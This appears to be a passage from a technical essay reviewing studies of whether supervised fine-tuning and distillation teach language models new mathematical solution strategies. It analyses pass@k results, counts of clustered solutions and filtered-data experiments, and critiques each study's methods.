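Accuracy changed most on the Medium tier. The starting model failed half of these problems on every attempt, but after fine-tuning on 1,000 traces its accuracy on the tier was about 90%. Part of this gain follows from the tier's definition, because a problem counts as Medium only if small fine-tuned models do well on it. The comparisons between training sets are more informative. The model needed at least 500 long traces in DeepSeek-R1's style to reach about 90%. When the training questions were the 1,000 collected by Muennighoff and colleagues, accuracy was 58.8% after training on Gemini's traces and 91.3% after training on DeepSeek-R1's.

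The branch of mathematics covered by the training traces hardly mattered. Students trained on a single branch scored between 87.5% and 92.9% on the Medium tier, and the one trained only on logic problems and puzzles did about as well as one trained on a mixture. Logic puzzles can't have taught that student many of the methods that AIME problems require, so on this tier the traces seem to have taught it how to work through a problem using methods it already had.

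Eight attempts are also far too few to show that the starting model lacked any ability. Yue and colleagues' much smaller Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the same 30 problems within 1,024 attempts. Sun and colleagues' starting model solved 10, and the version fine-tuned on 1,000 traces solved 26, so at least 16 problems were newly solved. The 7B model missed only seven of the 30, so it could already solve at least nine of those 16 occasionally, by reasoning or by luck.

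Training on more than a thousand traces made the student models more reliable, but it did not clearly enable them to solve more problems. Accuracy on the Hard tier rose from 28.4% to about 50%, while the number of problems solved at least once stayed between 23 and 26. Sun and colleagues describe Hard accuracy as growing with the logarithm of the amount of data, up to a ceiling of about 65%. They base that ceiling on one public model, OpenThinker2, which was trained on about a million traces and scored 64.6%. Its predecessor, trained on 114,000 traces, scored 47.9%, the same as Sun and colleagues' own student model trained on 5,000.

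To find out why students fail on Hard problems, Sun and colleagues split two of them into subquestions. One problem asks for the length of a chord in a circle drawn around a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10. A solver who uses coordinates has to place the triangle, find the circle, find where two tangents meet and then find where a line crosses the circle again. LIMO, the student that Ye and colleagues trained on 817 examples, got each of the first three subquestions right at least seven times in eight, but the last only twice in eight. If the steps succeed or fail independently, it should complete the whole chain 19% of the time, and it solved the full problem once in eight attempts. On the other problem, LIMO never calculated the volume of a tetrahedron correctly, but it got the other subquestions right every time. In both cases it could do most of the steps but failed at one demanding calculation.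 If it later solved such a problem, that would be stronger evidence of better algebra than of a different choice of method.

One of the Extremely hard problems asks for the probability that, after randomly colouring the corners of a regular octagon red or blue, you can rotate it so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. A good method is to split the problem by the number of blue corners, which can be at most four because each needs its own red position to land on. DeepSeek-R1 instead kept applying inclusion-exclusion to the eight rotations, which becomes very complicated. It could count the arrangements with exactly four blue corners when asked for those alone, but on the full problem it often gave a wrong answer after a long attempt.

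Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored almost zero on this tier at every data size. They would score this low if they got their strategies from the teacher, because the teacher rarely has a suitable one. They would also score this low if the traces taught no strategies and the problems were too hard. A stronger teacher that solves the octagon problem by cases would help to separate the two explanations. STILL-3, which can run Python code, scored 25.0% on the tier, despite the 10% limit in the tier's definition.

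Sun and colleagues also found that their students tended to solve problems in the same way. They had GPT-4o-mini summarise solutions to the Medium problems from students trained on different branches of mathematics, and rate how closely each summary matched DeepSeek-R1's. It rated about half the solutions almost identical in strategy and the rest mostly similar. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models may rely too heavily on familiar strategies. But without the same ratings for the starting model, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity came from training.

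The main experiments were repeated on AIME 2025, this time with three difficulty tiers. Scores on the Medium problems were again near-perfect after fine-tuning on 1,000 traces, while scores on the Hard problems again rose more slowly, following a roughly logarithmic curve.

### When more fine-tuning lowers pass@k

SFT can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on 30,000 short solutions to rephrased questions from GSM8K and MATH, for ten passes over the data. They sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at successive checkpoints. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Gemma's solutions to a given problem also became more alike, with fewer different answers and fewer different sequences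 of arithmetic operations.

Dang and colleagues trace the fall to the way success rates spread out across problems. If m is the average success rate on a benchmark and v its variance, they prove that

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + v]^(k/2).

For a given average success rate, a more uneven spread across problems lowers this limit. In Kim and colleagues' made-up benchmark, for example, the model with the uneven success rates led when given one attempt per problem but trailed when given two. Longer training pushed Gemma's success rates on GSM8K problems towards 0% and 100%, as one would expect if the model was settling on a single answer to each problem, right or wrong.

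When Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of a late checkpoint with those from the end of the first epoch, the resulting model kept the high pass@1 and recovered almost all of the lost pass@k. They compared stages of fine-tuning with each other, so the fall in pass@k from its early peak doesn't mean that the model ended below its level before fine-tuning.

This looks like the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result, but the training was also very different. DeepSeek's student models trained for two or three epochs on long, varied traces, while Dang and colleagues' models trained for ten epochs on short ones. Dang and colleagues ran one experiment closer to distillation, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, pass@16 and pass@32 never fell, but they rose more slowly from about the third epoch, while pass@1 kept rising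 at a steady rate.

The experiment with longer traces also used a larger model, more data, fewer passes over that data and test problems unlike the training ones, so its result can't be attributed to any one change. The original runs are better evidence about the amount of training, because the traces stayed the same while pass@k first rose and then fell. Continued training was therefore enough to cause the fall on that data.

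Training on short solutions doesn't have to narrow the range of solutions a model finds if the data includes several for each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a dataset with an average of 23 correct solutions per problem. SFT on one randomly chosen solution per problem was no better than RL when the model had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem, but SFT on all the solutions beat both RL and a combination of the two. Zhou and Li found a similar effect in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure the share a model finds. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new puzzles after training on one solution per puzzle, and 76.6% after training on eight.

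Using several teachers may help in the same way. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained 1.7B students on traces from one to five teachers, keeping the total number of traces fixed. Every student with more than one teacher beat the single-teacher student on unfamiliar mathematics problems at every number of attempts tested, although this comparison came after a further stage of RL.

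Long traces don't prevent narrowing either. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a version of Olmo 3 7B trained on 2.3 million long traces from two teachers in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They found that SFT had cut the variety in meaning of the final responses, with the reasoning removed, by 62% on average over 15 tasks. On GSM8K, however, every model they tested, including the base model, solved 94% to 97% of problems within 16 attempts. The benchmark is too easy to show a change in coverage, and the variety of final responses is weak evidence of the variety of methods in the reasoning.

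The most likely explanation for the fall in pass@k is therefore repeated training on too few different solutions. Trace length may also contribute, but none of these experiments varies it while holding the problems and the number of training passes fixed.

### Changes that a problem count misses

A model can stop using a solution method and still solve the same problems. Zhou and Li show this with a GSM8K question in which Henry baked 15 more than twice as many cookies as last year, dropped 5 and has 110 left. To find last year's number, one can work backwards by adding 5, subtracting 15 and halving the result to get 50, or call the number x and solve 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. After RL, it never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and it set up the equation in 53 of its correct solutions. Both models solve the problem, so pass@64 on it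 is 100% before and after RL.

Changing the prompt can also raise the number of solved problems without teaching the model a new method. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), adding instructions about how to approach a problem raised an untrained 1.7B model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 54.4%. The same kind of instruction lowered a 4B model's score from 63.3% to 55.8%, so no single prompt brings out everything a base model can do. On hard problems, correct answers reached through invalid reasoning distort the count more than prompt changes do. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model on 50 hard problems before RL, with its thinking mode switched off. The model reached the right answer at least once on 48% of the problems, but a judge found a valid solution on only 16%.

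Even when a model fails a problem in hundreds of attempts, it may only be failing to start the right way. Zhou and Li identified 28 opening moves in Countdown that a 3B model used early in RL training but never produced later in 320 attempts per puzzle. When they supplied the opening with a few words such as "Let me try: 4 *", the later model reached a valid solution 52.9% of the time, slightly more often than the early model had.

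The same could be true of a base model that never solves a problem its distilled version can solve. One way to check would be to give the base model the first line of the distilled model's solution. Finishing is easy in Countdown because only six to ten tokens remain after the opening. Zhou and Li also tested RL-trained models on mathematics problems, giving them first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model no longer did. The trained models finished correctly 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500. On harder problems, the decisive idea often comes much later than the first calculation, so a base model would need to get that far before researchers could tell whether it lacked the idea.

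## Counting the distinct correct and incorrect solutions a model produces

If SFT teaches a model new strategies, the model should find more ways to solve each problem, including problems it could already solve. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by sampling many solutions to each problem, grouping the ones with similar text, and counting the groups. SFT usually increased the number of groups of correct solutions, which they take as evidence that it teaches strategies the base model lacks.

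### How the counting works

Matsutani and colleagues compared published models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size they used a Qwen2.5 base model, a version of it trained with RL alone, the student that DeepSeek made from it by distillation, and a version of that student that Nvidia trained further with RL. They sampled 256 trajectories per problem from each model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier contest that students take to qualify for AIME. They then separated the trajectories with correct final answers from the rest and grouped the trajectories within each set.

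To compare two solutions, they used chrF, a measure of how many short sequences of characters two texts share. If P is the share of the first text's sequences that also occur in the second, and R is the share of the second text's sequences that also occur in the first, the version they used is

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R).

This formula gives R more weight than P, so Matsutani and colleagues calculated the score in both directions and took the average. For example, "adding" and "added" share the three-character sequence "add", although a measure based on whole words would find no overlap. "Adding" has four such sequences (add, ddi, din, ing) and "added" has three (add, dde, ded), so P is 1/4 and R is 1/3, which gives a score of 0.31. The reverse direction gives 0.26, so the average is 0.29, or 29 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

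The grouping starts with each solution in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are most similar on average, until no two clusters have an average similarity of at least 60. The number of clusters left is the count of the model's distinct solutions.

### What happened to the counts

Each cell gives the average number of correct clusters per problem, followed by the average number of incorrect ones.

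| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| 1.5B RL | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| 1.5B SFT | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| 1.5B SFT then RL | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |
| 7B base | 7.3 / 82.5 | 3.6 / 92.0 | 19.9 / 53.4 |
| 7B RL | 3.3 / 27.2 | 1.1 / 15.8 | 3.4 / 4.7 |
| 7B SFT | 39.1 / 38.8 | 16.3 / 46.8 | 23.8 / 11.6 |
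| 7B SFT then RL | 25.6 / 14.6 | 14.1 / 25.5 | 16.6 / 7.3 |
| 14B base | 7.5 / 157.5 | 6.7 / 151.2 | 32.8 / 98.2 |
| 14B RL | 1.9 / 23.4 | 1.0 / 17.5 | 3.6 / 6.8 |
| 14B SFT | 38.5 / 26.8 | 21.2 / 33.0 | 24.1 / 7.7 |
| 14B SFT then RL | 31.0 / 17.8 | 23.0 / 32.9 | 26.2 / 7.4 |

SFT raised the number of correct clusters in eight of the nine comparisons with a base model. The exception was the 14B model on AMC 2023, where the number fell from 32.8 to 24.1. RL alone lowered the number of both correct and incorrect clusters in every comparison.

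When RL followed SFT, it mainly removed incorrect clusters. The 1.5B model's incorrect count on AIME 2024 fell from 82.2 to 22.6, while its correct count stayed at about 22. RL also removed correct clusters in six of the nine comparisons. At 14B, RL hardly changed either count on AIME 2025 or AMC 2023. Accuracy didn't improve on those tests either, and Matsutani and colleagues suggest the training may not have worked there. They conclude that SFT adds correct solutions and RL then removes wrong ones, which would explain why developers use the two methods in that order.

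They also describe SFT as preserving incorrect solutions. That fits the 1.5B model, whose count of incorrect solutions on AIME 2024 barely changed. For the 14B model, SFT cut the count on the same test from 157.5 to 26.8. Incorrect solutions remain after SFT, but usually in far fewer clusters.

The pattern seen in mathematics also holds on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. Matsutani and colleagues took 128 samples per problem from the 7B models and raised the similarity threshold to 70. The base model had 23.6 correct and 54.4 incorrect clusters. RL alone reduced these to 5.8 and 4.6, while SFT alone raised the correct clusters to 48.9 and reduced the incorrect ones to 8.4. SFT followed by RL gave 26.6 correct and 3.5 incorrect clusters.

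DeepSeek's training data had several solutions for some problems, which alone might have made its students' solutions more varied. To check this, Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B base model for five epochs on s1K-1.1, a version of Muennighoff and colleagues' thousand-question set with one trace per question. Correct clusters rose from 4.4 to 6.9 on AIME 2024, from 4.4 to 8.3 on AIME 2025 and from 15.1 to 27.6 on AMC 2023. Incorrect clusters about doubled on both AIME sets and rose from 52.3 to 133.7 on AMC 2023. So correct clusters can increase without several traces per problem. However, most of the added clusters were incorrect, and on AIME the rise in correct clusters was much smaller than in DeepSeek's student.

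Matsutani and colleagues write that RL increased the number of correct solutions for Llama-3.1-8B, but the counts they report fell from 0.6 to 0.2 on AIME 2024, from 0.4 to 0.3 on AIME 2025 and from 10.7 to 2.3 on AMC 2023. DeepSeek's distilled Llama had counts of 34.4, 19.1 and 28.2 on the same benchmarks. The Llama results therefore show the same pattern as the Qwen results.

### Graphs of reasoning steps

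Matsutani and colleagues also looked at the individual steps within solutions. They split each trajectory into sentences and converted each sentence into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They pooled the sentences from all four models of a given size and sorted them into 2,000 clusters, each of which became a node in a graph. One node for the 14B models holds remarks such as "Wow, this is getting messy", while others hold a particular kind of calculation or interim summaries. An edge joins two nodes whenever a trajectory moves from a sentence in one to a sentence in the other. A model's 256 trajectories for one problem form one graph.

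They measured three things about each node: its share of all visits, the number of nodes it is joined to (its degree), and how often it lies on the shortest path between two other nodes (its betweenness centrality). When they ranked a graph's nodes by any of these, the values fell roughly exponentially,

X(R) ∝ 10^(−βR),

where R is a node's rank and β is the decay rate. A high β means that a few kinds of sentence do most of the work. On the first AIME 2024 problem, β for visits was 0.042 in the 1.5B base model, so visits fell tenfold about every 24 ranks. In the RL model they fell tenfold about every 12 ranks, and in DeepSeek's student about every 90.

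Matsutani and colleagues report that, overall, RL raises the decay rates about 2.5 times and SFT cuts them to about a third. They take this to mean that RL concentrates reasoning in a small set of steps, while SFT spreads it over many.

The direction of the changes in decay rates stayed the same with 1,000 or 3,000 clusters instead of 2,000, a different distance measure, or a different embedding model, but their sizes varied a good deal. In those checks, on the 7B models and AIME 2024, RL raised the decay rates by a factor of between 3 and 6, and SFT lowered them only to between 57% and 80% of the base model's level. In the s1K-1.1 replication, SFT lowered them to between 60% and 70%.

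None of these checks controls for solution length. DeepSeek's students write far more than their base models, and a model that writes ten times as many sentences will visit many more of the rare nodes, which flattens the decay. The clustering method, k-means, also tends to place more clusters where there are more sentences, so it divides the longer-writing models' text more finely. SFT could therefore flatten the decay without adding any new kind of step. Building the graphs from the same number of sentences for each model would remove much of this effect.

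Longer solutions don't necessarily contain more reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that an SFT model's failed attempts averaged 12,477 tokens, compared with 9,406 for its base model, although the SFT model went back to correct itself less often. The paper attributes the extra length mainly to imitation of wordy training examples.

The graphs show that SFT changes which kinds of sentence a model writes. Matsutani and colleagues compared how often pairs of models visited each node on AIME 2024, using a scale from 0 for identical use to 200 for no shared nodes. The base and RL models differed by 87 to 114, depending on model size, and the base and SFT models by 132 to 139. Adding RL to an SFT model produced a much smaller difference, 39 to 64. But a node full of remarks about messy algebra reflects a working habit, and an SFT model could visit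 many such nodes while still using the base model's methods.

The connections between nodes are ambiguous in the same way. Base models' graphs split into communities with few links between them, while SFT connected the whole graph more evenly. Both RL and SFT also increased the share of loops among groups of four nodes, which Matsutani and colleagues link to backtracking and checking. The trained models had similar shares of loops but very different accuracy, so loops can't explain much of that difference.

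### A higher success rate produces more clusters

Later work has adopted the main conclusion. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites Matsutani and colleagues as showing that SFT can increase the number of correct trajectories and so improve exploration. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises this line of work as "SFT explores, RL compresses". In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, however, a central question is still whether SFT teaches new abilities or mainly the surface form of the traces.

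The cluster counts may not settle whether fine-tuning teaches new strategies, because they depend partly on how many correct solutions a model produces. A model with 10 correct solutions to a problem can't have more than 10 clusters of correct solutions. If training raises its success rate, it will produce more correct solutions, and usually more clusters of them.

This limit was tight for the Llama base model, which averaged 237.6 incorrect clusters per problem on AIME 2024. At least that many of its 256 attempts were therefore wrong, and at most about 18 were right. The distilled model averaged 34.4 correct clusters, more than the base model could have had even if all its correct solutions had been different.

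Suppose that correct solutions to a problem come in 40 different wordings, all equally likely, and that training doesn't change this. The expected number of wordings among n correct solutions is

40 × [1 − (39/40)ⁿ].

A base model with 10 correct solutions in 256 attempts would produce about 9 distinct wordings, and a student with 140 correct solutions would produce about 39. In this example the count more than quadruples, although training has changed only the success rate, from 4% to 55%. The 7B model's count on AIME 2024 rose from 7.3 to 39.1. The example doesn't show that a higher success rate caused all of that rise, but the published counts don't rule it out.

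Researchers could correct for this by comparing equal numbers of correct solutions. They could draw 10 correct solutions at random from each model, cluster them, and average the number of clusters over many draws. In the example, both models would then average about 9 clusters. A student whose correct solutions were more varied would still have a higher average.

If the clusters stay fixed, the average doesn't even require repeated draws. For a model with N correct solutions, of which Nᵢ are in cluster i, the expected number of clusters in a random group of m solutions is

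Σᵢ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, m) / C(N, m)].

Each term has the same form as the estimate of pass@k because it is the chance that the group contains at least one member of that cluster. Ecologists use this correction, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species found in surveys of different sizes. Its drawback here is that the comparison leaves out problems the base model rarely solves, as in Lee and colleagues' counts of approaches.

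A rougher check using the published figures is to add each model's correct and incorrect clusters. Every mathematics count comes from 256 attempts, so this largely removes the effect of the model's success rate. The total fell after distillation in eight of the nine Qwen comparisons. On AIME 2024, it fell from 89.8 to 77.9 for the 7B model and from 165.0 to 65.3 for the 14B model. DeepSeek's students therefore didn't write more varied solutions overall than their base models, but a larger share of their clusters were correct. Some of the base models' clusters may be incoherent text, though, so the total is also an imperfect measure of varied reasoning. In the s1K-1.1 replication, by contrast, the total on AIME 2024 rose from 92.6 to 195.8.

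The result for RL is better supported. RL raises the number of correct solutions, which should raise the number of correct clusters, but the number of correct clusters fell in all nine comparisons, so the correct solutions must have become more alike in their wording. The same reasoning applies to the 14B student on AMC 2023, which had fewer correct clusters than its base model.

Matsutani and colleagues also use this fall to explain why base models overtake RL models in pass@k at large k. The averages don't establish this, because pass@k depends on whether at least one attempt succeeds. A problem that goes from seven correct clusters to three is still solved. The explanation works only for problems where RL removes every correct solution.

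### Similar methods in different words

Even with equal numbers of solutions, the clusters would still group solutions by wording rather than method. Lee and colleagues found that variety in wording and variety in method can change in opposite directions.

Two solutions that use the same method can end up in different clusters just because their lengths differ. If one is more than about 2.6 times as long as the other, their chrF score can't reach 60, even when the longer one contains every word of the shorter one. A student that sometimes rechecks its work at length and sometimes stops early could therefore produce several clusters of solutions that all use one method.

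Matsutani and colleagues print two pairs of wrong solutions to the AIME chord problem that Sun and colleagues split into subquestions. The two solutions from the 7B RL model have a similarity of 91.81. They use the same wrong equation, reach the same wrong answer of 157 and differ only in a few phrases. The two from DeepSeek's 7B student have a similarity of 29.56. Both state that the two tangents have equal length, bring in the power of a point (a rule relating the lengths of lines drawn through a circle) and mention coordinates as an option. One then starts to calculate the circle's radius, while the other starts to work out the length of a tangent. Readers could disagree about whether these are different approaches or two starts on the same one. The low score mostly reflects differences in wording.

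The counts also depend heavily on the threshold and text measure. BLEU, the alternative measure, compares sequences of words instead of characters. These are the correct and incorrect counts for the 7B models on AIME 2024.

| 7B model | chrF, threshold 60 | chrF, threshold 50 | BLEU, threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.3 / 82.5 | 3.3 / 48.3 | 8.2 / 97.3 |
| RL | 3.3 / 27.2 | 1.4 / 8.6 | 5.1 / 38.9 |
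| SFT | 39.1 / 38.8 | 5.6 / 6.8 | 85.2 / 97.6 |
| SFT then RL | 25.6 / 14.6 | 3.2 / 2.1 | 86.7 / 70.7 |

Matsutani and colleagues describe these results as consistent, and SFT does raise the number of correct clusters in every column. But the increase is about fivefold in the main analysis, less than twofold with the lower chrF threshold and tenfold with BLEU. At that lower threshold, the model that had SFT and then RL has no more correct clusters than the base model. If clusters corresponded to strategies, moving the threshold by ten points shouldn't remove six-sevenths of the student's clusters. These checks show that the direction of the result doesn't depend on one measure, but they can't show whether the clusters differ in solution method, because both measures compare wording.

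The counts don't show that the student's strategies were absent from the base model. Matsutani and colleagues clustered each model's solutions separately, so even a perfect count would give only the number of strategies in each model. A student could have 20 and its base model 10, even if the base model could produce all 20 at low probability. Clustering both models' correct solutions together would show which groups contain only the student's. But chrF would separate the student's long, conversational solutions from the base model's terse ones even where the mathematics is the same, so someone would still have to compare the methods.

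### Other differences between the models

The 1.5B and 7B Qwen base models and the RL models made from them can handle only 4,096 tokens, including the problem, while the distilled models had a limit of 16,000. If the shorter limit cut off solutions that would have been correct, it would lower the base models' correct counts and make the increase after SFT look larger. This can't explain the whole result, because the 14B and Llama base models had the longer limit and SFT still raised their correct counts on both AIME sets.

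The prompts also differed. DeepSeek's students received the format they were trained on, while the Qwen base models received a chat format, although Matsutani and colleagues expected them to do best without one. They used it to make the models mark the end of their answers clearly and to match the conditions of earlier studies. They didn't report cluster counts for the base models without the format, so its effect on the counts is unknown. The 1.5B models sometimes mixed Chinese with English, which would lower the overlap between solutions and make them look more different than they were, so the prompt told these models to answer only in English.

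The largest uncontrolled difference is the training data, as Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge. The SFT and RL models learned from different problems, and only the SFT models saw DeepSeek-R1's text. The s1K-1.1 run shows that the result doesn't depend on having several traces per problem. But the student didn't generate those traces either, so the run doesn't separate the effect of imitation as a training method from the effect of the text being imitated.

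*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which SFT used solutions sampled from an RL-trained model. The resulting model averaged 43.7 on general reasoning tests, against 43.8 for the RL-trained model, so the choice between imitation and reward made almost no difference to the score when the solutions came from the same source. Replacing some of the solutions with a larger number of unique correct ones gave 43.4, so extra variety in the training text didn't help here either.

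If this carries over to Matsutani and colleagues' models, SFT may expand and RL may squeeze largely because SFT trains on a stronger teacher's text and RL on the model's own. That would weaken their claim about the two training methods, but it would matter less for distillation, where the teacher's text might be the source of a new strategy. To test whether it is, researchers need to know which strategies the traces contain, as in *Select and Improve* (2026), where the training solutions worked forwards, backwards or in a mixture of the two.

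## Whether the traces transfer knowledge or a way of reasoning

A student can learn facts, theorems, solution strategies and other mathematical knowledge from a teacher's traces. It can also learn a way of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking results and changing course when stuck. Either can raise coverage, so a rise is good evidence that the student learned new strategies only if the way of reasoning can't explain it.

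### Training only on problems the base model can solve

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the transfer of knowledge from the transfer of a way of reasoning by comparing three models with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the student that DeepSeek distilled from it, and a third model that they trained themselves to try to give it a teacher's way of reasoning but none of the teacher's knowledge.

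Kim and colleagues began with the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 comes from. They sampled 256 attempts per problem from the base model and dropped the problems it never solved. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developer of the Qwen series, then wrote eight solutions to each remaining problem, and they fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct solutions per problem, chosen at random. They argue that the traces should not have added any knowledge, because the base model could already solve all of these problems. They call the fine-tuned model the reasoning-only model.

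Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 68%, against 60% for the base model, but the base model overtook it on both MATH-500 and AIME 2025 as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's student stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 70.0% (21 problems), against 56.7% (17 problems) for the base model. The base model solved no more problems when given another 256 attempts. A reasoning-only version of Qwen2.5-3B also gained accuracy without solving more problems at large k.

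The models differed most on the hardest problems that the base model could solve. The base model solved 18 MATH-500 problems one to four times each in 256 attempts. The reasoning-only model never solved seven of these, and DeepSeek's student never solved two. The base model solved another 34 problems 5 to 16 times each. The reasoning-only model solved ten of those fewer than five times, while DeepSeek's student solved all of them at least five times.

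Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation lets a model solve more problems only when it introduces new knowledge. They argue that a new way of reasoning alone raises accuracy on easier problems but makes the model lose the ability to solve some of the hardest ones, much as RL does. In a later version, *RLVR vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues say they "conjecture" this.

### Other differences between the two students

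The weaker wording is right because the students differed in many ways besides whether their traces contained new knowledge. The reasoning-only model trained on at most about 29,000 traces, all generated by QwQ-32B on MATH problems. DeepSeek's student trained on about 800,000 examples that came from a stronger model and covered code and science as well as mathematics. The amount of data, its range and the choice of teacher could each explain why only DeepSeek's student solved more problems.

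Kim and colleagues' filter also removed only about 210 of the 7,500 training problems, because the base model solved the other 97.2% at least once. The student may have failed to solve more problems only because it was a small model trained on a modest number of traces for fairly easy problems. A better comparison would add a student trained on equally many traces for problems the base model never solved. MATH has too few such problems, so the experiment would need a harder dataset.

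Even when a base model can solve a problem, the teacher's trace may use a method the model doesn't know. In the cube-tower problem, a base model might always split the towers into cases by colour, while the teacher's trace counts arrangements of all nine cubes. That trace would pass Kim and colleagues' filter and still teach a new strategy. If QwQ-32B's traces contained many such methods, the experiment would count against Kim and colleagues' explanation, because the student would have received new knowledge without solving more problems. To rule this out, they would have to filter traces by method as well as by problem.

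Chance accounts for some of the losses on hard problems. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 256, it has a 37% chance of failing every time in a fresh set of 256 attempts. At 4 in 256, the chance is 2%. If the 18 hardest problems were spread evenly between one and four successes, the base model would lose two or three of them on a second run. The two losses by DeepSeek's student are therefore not evidence of a decline. Seven losses probably are, unless the base model had solved most of the 18 only once.

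### Imitating solutions with no outside source

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a model can gain a lot from SFT without any knowledge from a stronger model. They fine-tuned each base model on up to eight of its own correct solutions per problem, and separately on solutions from an RL-trained version of the same model. Scores are percent accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | 1.5B | 3B |
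|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.6 | 54.9 |
| Base model fine-tuned on its own solutions | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Base model fine-tuned on the RL model's solutions | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| RL model | 74.8 | 63.6 |

The RL models had learned from MATH problems and their final answers, with no worked solutions provided. Training the 1.5B model to imitate their text still raised its accuracy by 11.6 points, about as much as RL had. Learning to write correct, complete solutions can't explain most of this gain, because the base model's own correct solutions would also have taught this, yet training on them added only 0.8 points.

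Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that RL produces good solutions that were absent from the base model's output. I don't think the experiment shows this, because a random sample of the base model's correct solutions mostly contains its usual ones, and the better solutions may have been rare rather than absent. Yue and colleagues checked perplexity on two AIME problems and found that the base model gave an RL-trained model's solutions fairly high probability, which also suggests that the better solutions were only rare.

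It isn't clear what made the RL models' solutions better. They weren't longer than the base models', and they contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let me recalculate". At least at this model size, a model can reason better without appearing more reflective.

### Training on problems the student solves reliably

Yu and colleagues used a stricter filter than Kim and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base eight attempts at each of about 17,000 competition problems, and for each model kept only the problems it answered correctly at least seven times. This left 444 problems for the 8B model and 643 for the 14B model. Qwen3-4B then wrote many solutions to each problem, to roughly match the number of traces in a comparison set, which had about 22,000 correct traces for 3,000 random problems.

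On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained only on these easy problems improved about as much as those trained on randomly chosen ones. The first group's improvement can't come from learning how to solve particular training problems, since those students could already solve nearly all of them.

Yu and colleagues also varied the number of problems while keeping the number of traces roughly constant. The teacher made 128 attempts at each of 500 problems at one extreme, and four attempts at each of 16,000 at the other. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.8% after training on either set, and for the other three models the two results differed by at most 1.2 points. If students learned methods problem by problem, training on 32 times as many problems should have helped.

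These results are the main support for the Behavioral Hypothesis, which holds that distillation mostly teaches a student to organise what it already knows. Kim and colleagues' seemingly conflicting view, that new knowledge matters, can also be right because the two groups measured different things. Yu and colleagues scored the students by average accuracy over 16 attempts, which estimates pass@1, and Kim and colleagues' reasoning-only model improved on that measure too. A student trained on easy problems could match one trained on random problems in average accuracy and still solve fewer of the hardest problems in 256 attempts.

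Yu and colleagues do report pass@16 for students trained on the correct traces for random problems, as a percentage averaged over the five benchmarks.

| Student | Average accuracy, before and after | Pass@16, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 → 26.5 | 50.5 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 → 42.8 | 62.8 → 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 → 39.2 | 56.3 → 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 → 29.2 | 49.3 → 60.7 |

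For the two Qwen3 models, the gain in pass@16 is about a third of the gain in average accuracy, as expected if most of the improvement were sharpening. For the Llama model, the two gains are almost equal, but sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether it learned to solve new problems. Measuring pass@k at a larger k for the students trained on easy problems would directly test Kim and colleagues' conjecture.

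A more serious problem is that some of the improvement may come only from learning the answer format. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse many of its answers. Training on easy problems would teach the format as well as training on hard ones, which would make their effects look more alike than they are.

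The teacher's size is some evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen3-4B has fewer parameters than either the 8B or the 14B student, so its traces are less likely to have contained mathematics that the students lacked. But it had been trained further after pretraining, and may have learned some methods then that the larger base models hadn't.

Yu and colleagues also draw the line between knowledge and behaviour in a place that matters for solution strategies. One of their examples asks for the value of

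(8/4) × (12/8) × (16/12) × … × (2008/2004).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. They classify the starting index and the arithmetic as factual knowledge, and noticing the cancellation as reasoning behaviour. But noticing the cancellation is also a solution strategy, so a student that had never used it before would have learned a new strategy. The Behavioral Hypothesis, as they define it, is therefore compatible with students learning some new strategies.

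### Hesitating and trying another approach

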